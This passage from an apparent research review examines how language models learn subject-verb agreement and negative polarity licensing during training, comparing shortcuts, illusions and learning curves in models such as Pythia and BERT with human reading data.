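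For a few verbs, including "observe", the preference between singular and plural briefly reversed at step 512, which neither shortcut predicts. The patterns also varied between training runs and were less stable in the smaller models. In this exploratory study, Michaelov and Arnett tested only English sentences with attractors in prepositional phrases. They used only one family of models because they knew of no other with several sizes, several seeds and enough early checkpoints.

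*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and one run of the 1-billion-parameter model. The models had to choose verbs to follow phrases like "The guard near the doctors", and got credit only if they chose the right verb for both "guard" and "guards". At training steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular forms ("is", "was" and "has"), and each got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the median score for the ten runs was 96.9 per cent.

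This confirms the early preference for the more frequent form of "be", but not the timing of the next phase. Michaelov and Arnett's models were already sensitive to the preceding noun by step 512. The two studies used different nouns, and Yao and colleagues also tested "was" and "has", so the exact step probably depends on the test sentences. A nearest-noun phase could also have started and ended between steps 512 and 2,000 without showing in the score for pairs, because a model that follows the nearest noun gets no credit either.

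Accuracy on these pairs fell slightly after step 2,000. Median accuracy across the ten runs was 91.7 per cent at the end of training, and the larger model fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. All the larger model's final errors were in sentences with an attractor. Yao and colleagues call the decline "somewhat mysterious", especially since the average margin in favour of the right verb had grown a little.

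### Why "admires" comes later than "knows"

Verbs whose singular form takes two tokens went through the same phases as other verbs, but generally later and with a smaller fall in accuracy. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that this is because the token that marks the verb as singular is further from the noun. In "The athlete knows", "knows" is one token and comes right after the noun. "Admires" is two tokens, so its second token comes two tokens after "athlete". A bigram model can learn that "knows" follows "athlete", but connecting "athlete" with the end of "admires" takes a trigram model. If models learn bigrams before trigrams, agreement should appear later for "admires".

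"Knows" and "admires" agree with their subjects in the same way, so grammar doesn't explain why the models are slower with "admires". The delay could come from splitting "admires" into two tokens, but it could also come from the word's rarity. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole, so two-token verbs are usually also rare. "Admires" occurs about 97,000 times in the training text, compared with 11 million times for "knows".

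### Frequency in a finished model

Verb frequency still matters at the end of training. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so they could count how often each verb appeared in the training data. They tested it on nonsense sentences such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". BERT's error rate was 15.6 per cent when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6 per cent when they never had. A model that had only memorised subject-verb pairs would have been wrong half the time on the unseen pairs, so BERT had learned something more general.

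The relative frequency of a verb's two forms made a much larger difference. When the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, BERT's error rate was 2.2 per cent. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent, the error rate was 62.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

To establish that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them from the training text, put back a controlled number, and trained new models. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of examples rose from 1 to 10,000. When they kept the frequency of one form constant and made the other more common, errors on the first form rose.

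These two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from BERT's internal vectors whether a verb was singular or plural and which of the two the sentence needed. For rare verbs, the probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own, which suggests that BERT could apply the rule but had not learned which form was singular and which was plural. When one form was much more common than the other, the probe for the verb's form did no worse, yet BERT tended to choose the common form. BERT had the information that the rule requires, but Wei and colleagues could not determine whether it failed to use that information or gave frequency more weight.

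So the frequency shortcut from the first few hundred training steps may never disappear completely. For most verbs the context outweighs it, and errors occur mainly where one form of the verb is much more common than the other.

### Attraction in people

Psychologists call an intervening noun's influence on the verb "agreement attraction", and studied it in people long before anyone tested language models for it. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) reports the standard reading experiment. Participants pressed a button to reveal each word of a sentence, and longer times between presses showed where they had difficulty. They read the verb faster in sentences like "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in sentences like "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both are ungrammatical.

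A plural noun after a singular subject makes an incorrect "were" easier to read past but does not reliably slow readers down at a correct "was". A singular noun after a plural subject has little or no effect. *The Reading Signatures of Agreement Attraction* (Lago, Acuña Fariña and Meseguer, 2021) confirmed the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a large eye-tracking study in Spanish. Attraction at the verb occurred mainly in ungrammatical sentences, but the attractor's number affected reading before the verb in both kinds.

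This asymmetry counts against the theory that readers sometimes store the wrong number for the subject. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* points out that they would do so before reaching the verb, so the mistake should slow them down at "was" as much as it speeds them up at "were". Wagers and colleagues argue instead that an unexpected "were" makes readers search their memory for a plural subject, and "cabinets" is a partial match. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* describes a more recent rival account, in which readers represent a phrase like "the editor of the magazines" as neither fully singular nor fully plural.

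Attraction differs from the nearest-noun shortcut, since Wagers and colleagues also found it in sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the subject is the nearest noun before the verb and the attractor is further away.

### Attraction in eleven finished models

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, gave the sentences of Wagers and colleagues to eleven finished Transformers with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The models were from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma families. Instead of accuracy, they compared the surprisal of the verb in bits. One bit more means that the model gave the word half the probability. The comparison with people assumes that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal.

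The first set had 192 sentences of the form "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". When the subject was singular, a plural attractor such as "posters" lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits on average, making the word about five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect. As in people, the effect was much smaller with plural subjects (about 0.4 bits), but it was still statistically significant in nine of the models.

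Because the word "unsurprisingly" stands between the attractor and the verb, a bigram model would predict the same verb whether the attractor was "poster" or "posters". Longer n-grams would not help much either, since a sequence like "posters unsurprisingly were" must be extremely rare. Attraction in these fully trained models therefore has a more general cause than memorisation of which verbs follow which nouns.

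The attractor's influence is also weaker than the subject's. In von der Malsburg and Padó's average figures for singular subjects, "was" is about 150 times as probable as "were" when the attractor is singular, and still about 30 times as probable when it is plural. Counting right and wrong choices would probably have shown almost no errors.

Attraction may show up only in ungrammatical sentences because "were" starts out much less likely than "was". In the same figures, a plural attractor raises the probability of "were" from about 0.00015 to 0.00076. Even if all of that increase were taken from "was", which starts at about 0.022, the surprisal of "was" would rise by only 0.04 bits. The models therefore don't need to search their memory for a plural subject to show the same asymmetry as people.

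Attraction did not depend on the number of parameters, at least over this range. If small capacity caused attraction, the larger models should have shown less of it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training text and in the number of languages they cover.

The other set had 384 sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote". A model that followed the nearest noun would ignore "marines" and choose "wants". But in the eight models outside the XGLM family, the plural "marines" made "want" less surprising, as it does for people. This is hard to explain with a pure nearest-noun shortcut.

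Von der Malsburg and Padó called the other results for these sentences "chaotic". In ten of the eleven models, a correct "want" was less surprising after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers", the opposite of what attraction predicts. When subject and verb were both singular, some models showed an effect in one direction, some in the other and some showed none. No model reproduced the full human pattern.

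Von der Malsburg and Padó consider several explanations. Content verbs such as "wants" are harder to predict than "was", so the models' estimates may be less reliable. If so, larger models should do better, but the Gemma models differed most from people and the GPT models came closer. Alternatively, the models may work differently from human memory. A Transformer can access the whole sentence at once, whereas people search a limited, error-prone memory.

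Von der Malsburg and Padó also suggest that the models may have learned attraction from mistakes in their training text. In that case it would not be a shortcut, because a model that predicts what people write has to predict their errors too. Odds of 30 to 1 would be right if writers used the wrong verb form in about 3 per cent of such sentences. Counting the errors in the training text would test this, but they leave that for later work.

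### Is n-gram behaviour a confound or an explanation?

Michaelov and Arnett offer two interpretations of their results. If bigram statistics are enough to pass a test of agreement, the test may not be measuring agreement. Alternatively, because related words in natural language tend to be close together, n-gram predictions may be grammatical most of the time. N-gram behaviour would then explain why models are usually grammatical, and it would make little sense to treat it as a flaw in the test.

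For the first few hundred training steps, a model could seem to be matching verbs either to their subjects or to the previous word. Choosing "are" after "The keys" shows only that it can use the previous word, which is also enough to get most verbs right in ordinary text.

The n-gram explanation is much weaker for finished models. Attraction across "unsurprisingly" and BERT's performance on new subject-verb combinations both count against it. Yao and colleagues found more direct evidence in the finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They identified ten neurons that respond to plural subjects, one attention head that carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons that adjust the prediction there. Patching in these components' activations from the same sentence with the subject's number changed moved the model's preference 83 per cent of the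 way towards the other verb form. This worked about as well for sentences with relative clauses and sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when an adverb such as "often" came right before the verb. The mechanism can therefore track the subject over distances that an n-gram model cannot, but it still depends somewhat on the kind of word just before the verb.

Human reading times support the same conclusion. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) compares them with model surprisal at verbs up to nine words from their subjects. When four words separated the subject and verb, neural models' surprisal correlated with reading times at the verb at 0.31 to 0.39. The correlation for n-gram models was about 0.15, and their surprisal did not improve on predictions from the word's length and frequency.

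Knowledge of which words go together may also help a model to find the rule. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, trained small Transformers on an artificial language in which all the nouns in a sentence were singular or all were plural. "Agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" were therefore both right every time, much as they would be in English text without attractors. Hobbs and McCoy varied how strongly each verb was associated with particular subjects. The share of a verb's *r*-th most common subject was

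$$f(r) = \frac{K}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where *K* makes the shares add up to one. With *α* at 0, all 30 possible subjects were equally common. With *α* at 1.4, the most common one accounted for about 40 per cent of the verb's uses.

They then tested the models on sentences where the subject differed in number from the other nouns and had never occurred with that verb. With *α* at 0, the models did poorly, although no wrong rule had been more accurate in training than the correct one. They were nearly perfect with *α* around 1.4, but did poorly again at much higher values because they had learned particular word pairs and could not generalise to new ones.

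Hobbs and McCoy propose that in "the dog on the couch barks", the association between "dog" and "barks" lets the learner identify which noun the verb belongs to. After many such cases, the learner can learn the position of the subject and no longer needs the association. The test doesn't show which wrong rule the unsuccessful models used, since the nouns before and after the subject both had the wrong number. Hobbs and McCoy measured an *α* of 1.43 in English speech to children, close to the best value for their models. They draw no strong conclusion from the match, because their artificial sentences are much simpler than real ones.

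## What shortcuts appear in the licensing of words such as "ever"?

Early in training, a language model may make a verb agree with the nearest noun rather than with its subject. Models can make a similar mistake with "ever", which needs a negation or another licensor in the right structural position, by accepting one that is merely nearby. Paape found this mistake in the smallest Pythia model tested and, early in training, in a larger one. The larger model then seemed to follow the rule, but made a different error late in training.

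### One rule, two shortcuts

According to *Chapter 7* of a linguistics textbook from eCampusOntario, a negation can license a negative polarity item (NPI) such as "ever" only if it is "in a structurally higher position than the NPI". The two shortcuts are to accept an NPI after any earlier negation and to favour an NPI whenever a negation is close by. The three versions of Paape's sentences separate these possibilities.

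| Opening of the sentence | Does the rule allow "ever"? | Any earlier negation | Nearby negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shareholders that the executives misled have … | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| The shareholders that no executives misled have … | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| The shareholders that the executives misled have … | No | No | No |

The relevant "no" is seven words before the gap, and the misleading one is four words before it. A 5-gram model uses only the last four words, so it would have access only to the misleading "no".

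English speakers make a milder mistake with these sentences. When they have to judge quickly, they rate the sentence with the embedded "no" as more acceptable than the one with no negation, although both are ungrammatical. Psychologists call this the NPI illusion. According to Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, the illusion disappears when people can take their time, and it occurs only with a word like "no" or "few" in front of the embedded noun. A "not" or "never" inside the relative clause does not cause it, so people are not simply accepting any earlier negation.

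### The illusion fades in larger models

Paape gave 72 openings in these three conditions to fully trained Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and to eight training checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. As described earlier, the score compares NPIs of any kind with everything else among a model's 50 most likely continuations.

| Pythia model | Training step | Openings that prompt the most NPIs |
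|---|---|---|
| 160 million | Final | Embedded "no", ahead of main-clause "no" |
| Sizes in between | Final | Main-clause "no", then embedded "no", then no negation |
| 12 billion | Final | Main-clause "no", with no illusion |
| 1.4 billion | 1,000 | Embedded "no" |
| 1.4 billion | 10,000 | Main-clause "no", with no illusion |
| 1.4 billion | Later checkpoints | Main-clause "no", then embedded "no", then no negation |

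The smallest model behaves as if it used the nearby negation. This goes beyond the human illusion, because people do not prefer the embedded "no" to the main-clause one. From the next size up, a main-clause "no" correctly prompts more NPIs than an embedded one, but an embedded "no" still prompts more than no negation at all. The effect of the embedded "no" shrinks as the models grow and is absent in the largest. Paape takes the trend to mean that larger models can encode a more complex constraint.

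Earlier results make the size trend less certain. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 sets of sentences with openings such as "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever". In all four models, "ever" had a lower surprisal after the embedded "no" than in a sentence with no negation. GPT-3 is far larger than any Pythia model, so if the size trend held, it should not have shown this effect.

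The results may differ because the two studies use different measures. If "ever" has a probability of 0.0005 after an embedded "no" and 0.0001 without a negation, a comparison of surprisals would show the fivefold difference. But "ever" may be too unlikely in both cases to reach the top 50 continuations, and Paape's measure would then show no tendency to produce NPIs after either opening. The illusion in the largest Pythia model may therefore have become too weak for Paape's measure to detect, rather than disappeared.

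Zhang and colleagues also tried other negations in the relative clause. "Never" lowered the surprisal of "ever" in all four models, which it does not do for people. "Did not" and "didn't" had no such effect, so these models were not simply reacting to any earlier negation. When the researchers scored whole sentences instead of the single word, the illusion with "no" disappeared and all four models showed one with "didn't". They leave this discrepancy unexplained. It may be partly because a whole-sentence score also reflects how common "no villager" is compared with "the villager", which has nothing to do with licensing.

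### An illusion that comes back

At step 1,000, the 1.4-billion-parameter model produces many NPIs after an embedded "no". A preference for nearby words is unsurprising at this stage, because the model has processed less than 1 per cent of its training text. By step 10,000, its pattern resembles that of the finished 12-billion-parameter model. However, the embedded "no" regains some influence at later checkpoints, and the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model has the illusion. The rule therefore does not simply replace the shortcut, although Paape had thought it possible that models would become immune to the illusion in this way.

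Main-clause "no" still prompts the most NPIs, so the model has not gone back to its step-1,000 shortcut of favouring the nearest negation. It seems to have learned something close to the rule while also giving some weight to a negation in the wrong place. Paape's example of a shortcut that a model may take because it needs to be an efficient encoder is the early pattern and its counterpart in the smallest model. The late illusion is a separate problem, and the need for efficiency does not explain why it should appear after a period with no illusion.

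The illusion may never have disappeared. At step 10,000, NPIs may have been too improbable in both ungrammatical conditions to reach the top 50, and further training may have raised their probability enough for the difference to show. Measuring the surprisal of "ever" directly at the same checkpoints would test this.

This sequence could also be an accident of one training run. The experiment used only one seed and had no checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 50,000. Some of the runs in *Sometimes I am a Tree* kept switching between two rules, and such a run could produce this sequence by chance. But models of neighbouring sizes show the same illusion at the end of training, so chance is a less likely explanation for the final result than for the gap at step 10,000.

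A third explanation is that the model learns the error from writers, who presumably make it occasionally. A model that keeps improving at predicting text would pick it up late in training. This fits the training curve but not the results for size. The 12-billion-parameter model should be at least as good at imitating writers' errors, yet it shows no illusion on the same measure.

Limited capacity fits both sets of results better. Sentences that distinguish the rule from the shortcut "any earlier negation" must be rare, so a smaller model might lose some precision on them as it learns other things, while a larger model could keep it. There is a faint parallel in agreement, where the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that Yao and colleagues tested also got slightly worse after step 2,000, and its remaining errors were all in sentences with an attractor. This is speculation, however, because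 Paape followed only one model size through training. The ten PolyPythia runs with 410 million parameters would be good ones to check, because the finished Pythia model of that size also has the illusion.

### Details too small to be missed

Paape ran the same kind of experiment on "No detail is too small to be missed", a sentence that fools people much more thoroughly. Readers take it to mean that one should miss nothing, however small. Literally, it means that every detail, however small, can be missed. Psychologists call this a depth charge sentence, and the best-known example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

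The experiment had 64 openings in eight conditions, and every opening ended in "be". The sensible continuation is a positive verb such as "noticed" after "This detail is too small to be", and a negative verb such as "ignored" after "Very small details can simply be". These control conditions test whether a model can handle negation and "too" at all. A model has the illusion to the extent that it continues "No detail is too small to be" with verbs like "missed".

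The results are the opposite of those for "ever". Small models correctly continue the "no" openings with positive verbs, and larger models shift towards negative ones. Even the largest model's results for these openings fall between those for the positive and negative controls, whereas people's are firmly on the negative side. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the controls begin to separate around training step 10,000, and the "no" openings stay with the positive controls.

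The small models may be getting the right answer through a shortcut. Paape points out that a model can predict "noticed" from "too small to be" alone, without using the start of the sentence. This gives the literally correct answer, which nearly every human reader gets wrong. A larger model that also uses the initial "no" may do worse, so an increase in errors does not always mean that a model relies more on shortcuts.

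It is unclear how general the size trend is. Zhang and colleagues found the depth charge illusion on surprisal only in RoBERTa and GPT-3, the later model in each pair, which tentatively supports the trend. But Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, found no clear trend with size when they asked 31 models questions such as "Can you ignore head injuries?" Within the Qwen family, accuracy rose from 51 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 79 per cent at 14 billion, but in Gemma it fell from 65 per cent at 1 billion to 55 per cent at 4 billion. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people, who read the sentences one word at a time and had five seconds to answer.

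The two tasks may not measure the same thing. A model could work out that the literal answer is "yes" and still predict "missed" as the next word, because that is what people write.

### Three accounts of why people are fooled

Paape uses these results to compare three theories about human readers. On the shallow-processing account, people skip part of the grammatical analysis. They accept "ever" without checking where the "no" is, or let "no" negate "missed" because the result makes sense. On the rational-inference account, they analyse the grammar correctly, but for a sentence they think the speaker meant, such as "No detail is so small as to be ignored". On the grammaticalisation account, "No X is too Y to Z" is an idiom that speakers store with its own meaning, so readers make no error. Linguists have proposed this last account only for depth charge sentences.

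Paape argues that a model trained only to predict the next word cannot reason about what a speaker meant to say. Since such models still have both illusions, rational inference is not needed to explain the illusions, though it might account for some of the differences between models and people. This argument depends on what counts as inference. The rational inference theory only requires people to weigh how probable different slips of the tongue are, which they can do unconsciously. A model trained on text that contains slips might learn similar probabilities.

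Zhang and Gibson's experiments support a version of rational inference that begins with memory. On their account, readers remember nouns and verbs better than small words such as "the" and "no", and reconstruct the small words when they need them. A reader may then swap the two determiners in "The authors that no critics recommended", which puts "no" where it licenses "ever". If so, the illusion should be stronger when the determiners are more alike and easier to confuse.

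They tested this in six untimed experiments with about 50 people each. They measured the similarity of two determiners by how alike their word vectors are. "Few" and "many" were the most similar pair, at 0.83, compared with 0.52 for "no" and "the". "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" still produced an illusion without time pressure. So did the version with "most" and "few", but the usual version with "the" and "no" did not.

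Across the seven pairs, similarity and the strength of the illusion had a correlation of 0.88, which Zhang and Gibson did not test formally because there were so few pairs. Every pair with "few" had a higher estimated illusion strength than its counterpart with "no", so "few" may be more confusing in this position regardless of similarity. The order within the "few" pairs does support the similarity explanation. The illusion was strongest with "many", followed by "most", "all" and "the", and the pairs with "many" and "most" are the two most similar.

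This mechanism cannot apply directly to a Transformer, which has access to every earlier word and does not have to rebuild "the" and "no" from a fading memory. People and models may therefore make the same error for different reasons. If Pythia were tested on the sentences with "few" and "many" and also showed a stronger illusion, the similarity effect would no longer be evidence specifically for fading memory.

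Grammaticalisation fits the effect of model size on the depth charge results quite well. The construction is rare, so a model would need a lot of capacity to store its special meaning. But the same reasoning predicts a shift towards "missed" late in training, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model does not show one. Larger models also choose negative verbs more often after "This detail is not too small to be", which is not a known idiom. Paape prefers a combination of the three accounts, in which similar stored constructions interfere with one another.

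### The same test in 33 languages

All of these illusion experiments were in English. Güven and colleagues built the sentence pairs in BLiMPPI from natural sentences in 33 languages. To make the ungrammatical sentence in each pair, they removed the licensor or replaced it with a positive word, as in the Swedish equivalents of "Few of them ever saw her again" and "Some of them ever saw her again". Native speakers and others checked a sample, and in 9.6 per cent of their judgements they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The team corrected or dropped those pairs, but some of the unchecked pairs are probably faulty too.

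In BLiMP's NPI pairs, the ungrammatical sentence usually has no licensor, so a model that accepted an NPI after any earlier negation would pass nearly every pair. A high score therefore does not show that a model has learned the structural part of the rule.

Güven and colleagues found no better predictor of where models go wrong than whether a 5-gram model, which uses only local word sequences, also gets the pair wrong. Yet the finished models clearly do more than follow local sequences. In Persian, the 5-gram model chose the right sentence in only 34 per cent of 449 pairs, so local sequences usually favoured the wrong one. The multilingual models averaged 95 per cent on the same pairs.

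Accuracy also fell in every model as the number of tokens between the NPI and its licensor grew, though the effect was weaker in larger models. For the n-gram models, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.62. A preference for nearby licensors would produce this pattern, but so would the correct rule in a model that sometimes loses information about distant words. Distinguishing these explanations requires sentences with a second negation in the wrong place, like Paape's.

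Languages differ in how predictable these words are. In Polish, "nikt" ("nobody") needs a negated verb, so "nobody came" is literally "nobody not came". Questions and conditionals, which allow "ever" in English, rarely license such words in Polish. As one would expect, this stricter system was easier to learn for the n-gram models and for small models trained on one language, by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Large multilingual models showed almost no difference.

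Güven and colleagues tested when seven models learn licensing by checking each one at several points in training. Each model was trained on text in a single language, equivalent to 20 million English words and repeated ten times. In six languages, accuracy settled by the fifth checkpoint. In Turkish, it rose above chance only at the fourth. They think the tokeniser is responsible, because Turkish marks negation with a suffix inside the verb, as in "yaptı" ("did") and "yapmadı" ("did not do"). The delay resembles the one with "admires", whose singular ending is also a separate token. The test pairs seldom contain a misplaced negation, so the accuracy curves could not reveal an illusion that appears and then disappears during training.

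### One licensing mechanism or several?

Negation is only one of many contexts that license "ever". The word is also acceptable in questions and after "if", "only" and superlatives, as in "the fastest kid that had ever run". A model could have learned one property that all these contexts share, or a separate cue for each.

Semanticists have long proposed such a property, called downward monotonicity. In a downward monotone context, a sentence stays true when a general term is replaced with a more specific one. If Mary didn't eat cookies, she didn't eat chocolate cookies. The inference fails without the negation, since Mary may have eaten cookies of another kind. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, argue that LSTMs learn this property and use it to predict where NPIs can go.

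A simple classifier, trained on a model's internal state just before the NPI, identified whether the context was downward monotone with 97 per cent accuracy. When it was trained on eight of the nine kinds of context and tested on the one left out, its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for five kinds but reached only 66 per cent for superlatives. The classifier's weights also resembled those the model used to predict NPIs. When the model's 50,000 vocabulary items were ranked by this resemblance, the median rank of 11 NPIs was 9.

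A classifier can detect information that a model doesn't use, and even this resemblance is only a correlation. Jumelet and colleagues ran a better test of the generalisation by changing the training text. They removed every sentence with an NPI in one kind of context, trained new models, and checked whether the models still gave NPIs a higher probability in that context than in a similar one that does not license them. A model that guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time.

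| Licensor | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy without NPIs in that context |
|---|---|---|
| "No" before a noun | 93% | 89% |
| Adverbs such as "rarely" | 88% | 81% |
| "Only" | 84% | 74% |
| "Not" | 82% | 69% |
| "If" | 80% | 65% |
| Superlatives | 76% | 72% |

The models generalised to contexts where their training data had contained no NPIs, which memorised word combinations cannot explain. But they also relied on such combinations to some extent. Removing the training examples of NPIs with "if" reduced the margin over guessing in that context from 30 points to 15.

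DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023) object in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy* that a single property could not be enough, because different NPIs accept different contexts. "Exactly", in its NPI use, needs a negation. "Yet" is acceptable with a superlative, as in "the best book yet", but "any" in phrases like "any better" is not. After "I wonder which", this use of "any" is acceptable but "yet" is not. They tested eight NPIs in nine contexts on models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared each model's probabilities with a table of which combinations are grammatical.

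The models matched the table well on "ever" but often poorly on "yet". Conditionals were the easiest context overall, and DeCarlo and colleagues suggest that this is because the word "if" marks them so plainly. In left-to-right models, the correlation with the table was generally above 0.5 for conditionals and near zero for indirect questions such as "I wonder which". This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned a collection of cues, some easier to spot than others. The table's judgements were yes-or-no entries from the linguistic literature, which the researchers checked against their own intuitions, so the table may account for some of the mismatch.

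"Exactly" was among the best-learned items, perhaps because it has only one licensor to learn. Güven and colleagues tested whether this holds in general with a measure they call licensing entropy:

$$H(\ell) = -\sum_{e} p_e \log_2 p_e$$

Here *pₑ* is the share of the item's uses that occur in context *e*. An item that occurs only with negation has an entropy of 0, and one that occurs equally often in four contexts has an entropy of 2. Higher entropy went with significantly lower accuracy in only one of the twelve multilingual models. DeCarlo and colleagues had found the opposite on average, with a closer match for items that accept more contexts, though "exactly" looks like an exception.

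The most direct evidence about mechanisms comes from intervening in the network. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching on Pythia and Gemma models to compare eight NPI contexts with seven filler-gap constructions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three attention heads carried the information in every filler-gap construction. For NPIs, the important components differed between contexts. For example, information about "no" before a noun reached the end of the opening in earlier layers than information about other licensors.

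They then amplified the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5 times and ran BLiMP. Accuracy rose on most filler-gap sets that had room for improvement. It also rose on agreement across a distracting noun and in several other categories, including NPIs. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these heads may help track sentence structure in general. NPI licensing may therefore use some of the same components as other constructions, even if each licensor also depends on components of its own. The researchers compared checkpoints only for filler-gap constructions, so the study does not show when the components for NPIs form.

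The findings of Jumelet and colleagues and of Kumon and Yanaka can be reconciled. Jumelet and colleagues examined the model's state just before the NPI, while Kumon and Yanaka examined which components produce that state. Different attention heads could detect "no", "if" and "only" and all contribute to the same final signal that an NPI may follow. Kumon and Yanaka make a similar point about earlier work on filler-gap constructions, where different components could have produced similar states. The networks also differ, since an LSTM has no attention heads to specialise.

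If each licensor has its own route through the network, each may also have its own shortcut, and a model might stop using these shortcuts at different times. Paape's NPI openings all use "no", so they cover only one of these routes.

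## Why do some wrong preferences persist?

Language models correct many of their early grammatical errors, but not all. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model that came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences in about a third of BLiMP's 67 sets. Most of these preferences appeared early in training. Manna and colleagues suspect that misleading pairs of neighbouring words push a model in the wrong direction before it can use longer contexts, and that it then keeps the wrong preference. But they may also have stopped training before the model could correct itself.

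### Sorting 67 learning curves

Their model is a 12-layer Transformer with the architecture of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They trained it once, on the 100 million words of BabyLM, a collection of transcribed speech, subtitles, books and simple encyclopedia articles that is closer to a child's experience than web text is. The checkpoints run from step 100 to step 30,800 and are closest together at the start.

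At each checkpoint, they measured the perplexity (PPL) of every test sentence, which is the exponential of its average surprisal per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens at every position would have a perplexity of 50. For each BLiMP set, they then compared the 1,000 grammatical sentences with the 1,000 ungrammatical ones:

$$\Delta = \log \sum_{j=1}^{1000} \text{PPL}(\text{good}_j) \;-\; \log \sum_{j=1}^{1000} \text{PPL}(\text{bad}_j)$$

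This perplexity gap should be negative. A positive gap means that the model predicts the grammatical sentences less well than the ungrammatical ones. Manna and colleagues averaged the gap over the first 30 per cent of the checkpoints and over the last 30 per cent, then grouped the sets by the signs of the two averages.

| Early preference | Late preference | Number of sets | Average change point (step) |
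|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 | 7,351 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 | 20,367 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 5,542 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | – |

Because the formula adds up perplexities, a few very improbable sentences can decide the sign. Suppose three grammatical sentences have perplexities of 100, 100 and 5,000, and their ungrammatical partners have 200, 200 and 4,000. The model gets two of the three pairs right, but the gap is log 5,200 − log 4,400, or about +0.17, which counts as wrong. The sign also doesn't reflect the size of the gap, and Manna and colleagues describe five of the 24 wrong sets as barely separated. In one of the 24, which tests agreement with irregular plurals such as "children", the gap has the right sign over the last five checkpoints.

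### When does the gap open?

The last column of the table comes from a method called CUSUM, which looks for the point where a series of measurements shifts to a new level. For each checkpoint *t*, it compares the average gap after that checkpoint with the average up to it:

$$C_t = \big|\, \overline{\Delta}_{\text{after } t} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{up to } t} \,\big|$$

The bars stand for averages, and the change point is the *t* that gives the largest value. If the gap at six checkpoints is 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, splitting the series after the third checkpoint gives 0.3, and splitting it one checkpoint earlier or later gives 0.225.

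By this measure, the sets that are wrong throughout change at about the same time as those that are right throughout, and the nine late sets change significantly later. Manna and colleagues conclude that the model goes through a formative phase, ending around steps 5,000 to 7,000, in which it settles many grammatical distinctions, some of them wrongly. They also found that the attention weights of different layers began to diverge between about steps 4,000 and 6,000.

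The individual change points don't support that timing. Only two of the 67 lie between steps 5,000 and 7,000. Of the 24 wrong sets, 18 have a change point at step 2,300 or earlier and five at step 13,000 or later, so the average of 5,542 falls in a range with hardly any change points.

These extremes may be partly due to the method. If a gap grows by the same amount at each checkpoint, the formula gives the same value wherever the series is split, so the choice of split depends on noise. The noise is greatest near the ends, where one of the two averages includes only a few checkpoints. The usual version of the statistic gives such splits less weight. A different method put the average change point between steps 6,234 and 6,994 for all three groups. Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM partly because it distinguished the groups more clearly, which is a reason to be cautious about the difference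 it found.

### The Bigram Hypothesis

Michaelov and colleagues found that early in training, a model's predictions resemble those of an n-gram model. Manna and colleagues' Bigram Hypothesis is that word pairs determine how the model performs on a BLiMP set at this stage. If bigram statistics strongly favour the ungrammatical sentences, the model forms the wrong expectations, and correcting them takes a great deal of training because the evidence against them is weak and comes late.

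Their main example is this pair:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to.
- Patrick is about to talk to.

In the first sentence, Patrick is the person one talks to, so nothing needs to follow the last "to". In the second, Patrick does the talking, and the person he talks to is missing. A model has to connect "irritating" or "about" with the end of the sentence to tell which sentence is complete.

A bigram model can't do this. Both sentences end in "to talk to", so only "is irritating to" and "is about to" can make a difference. In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. "To" is about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about", so the ungrammatical sentence comes out about 649/3, or 216, times as probable. Manna and colleagues give bigram perplexities of 96.1 for the ungrammatical sentence and 1,351.2 for the grammatical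 one. The ratio of the two, about 14, is close to the 14.7 (√216) expected from a factor of 216 spread over two word pairs.

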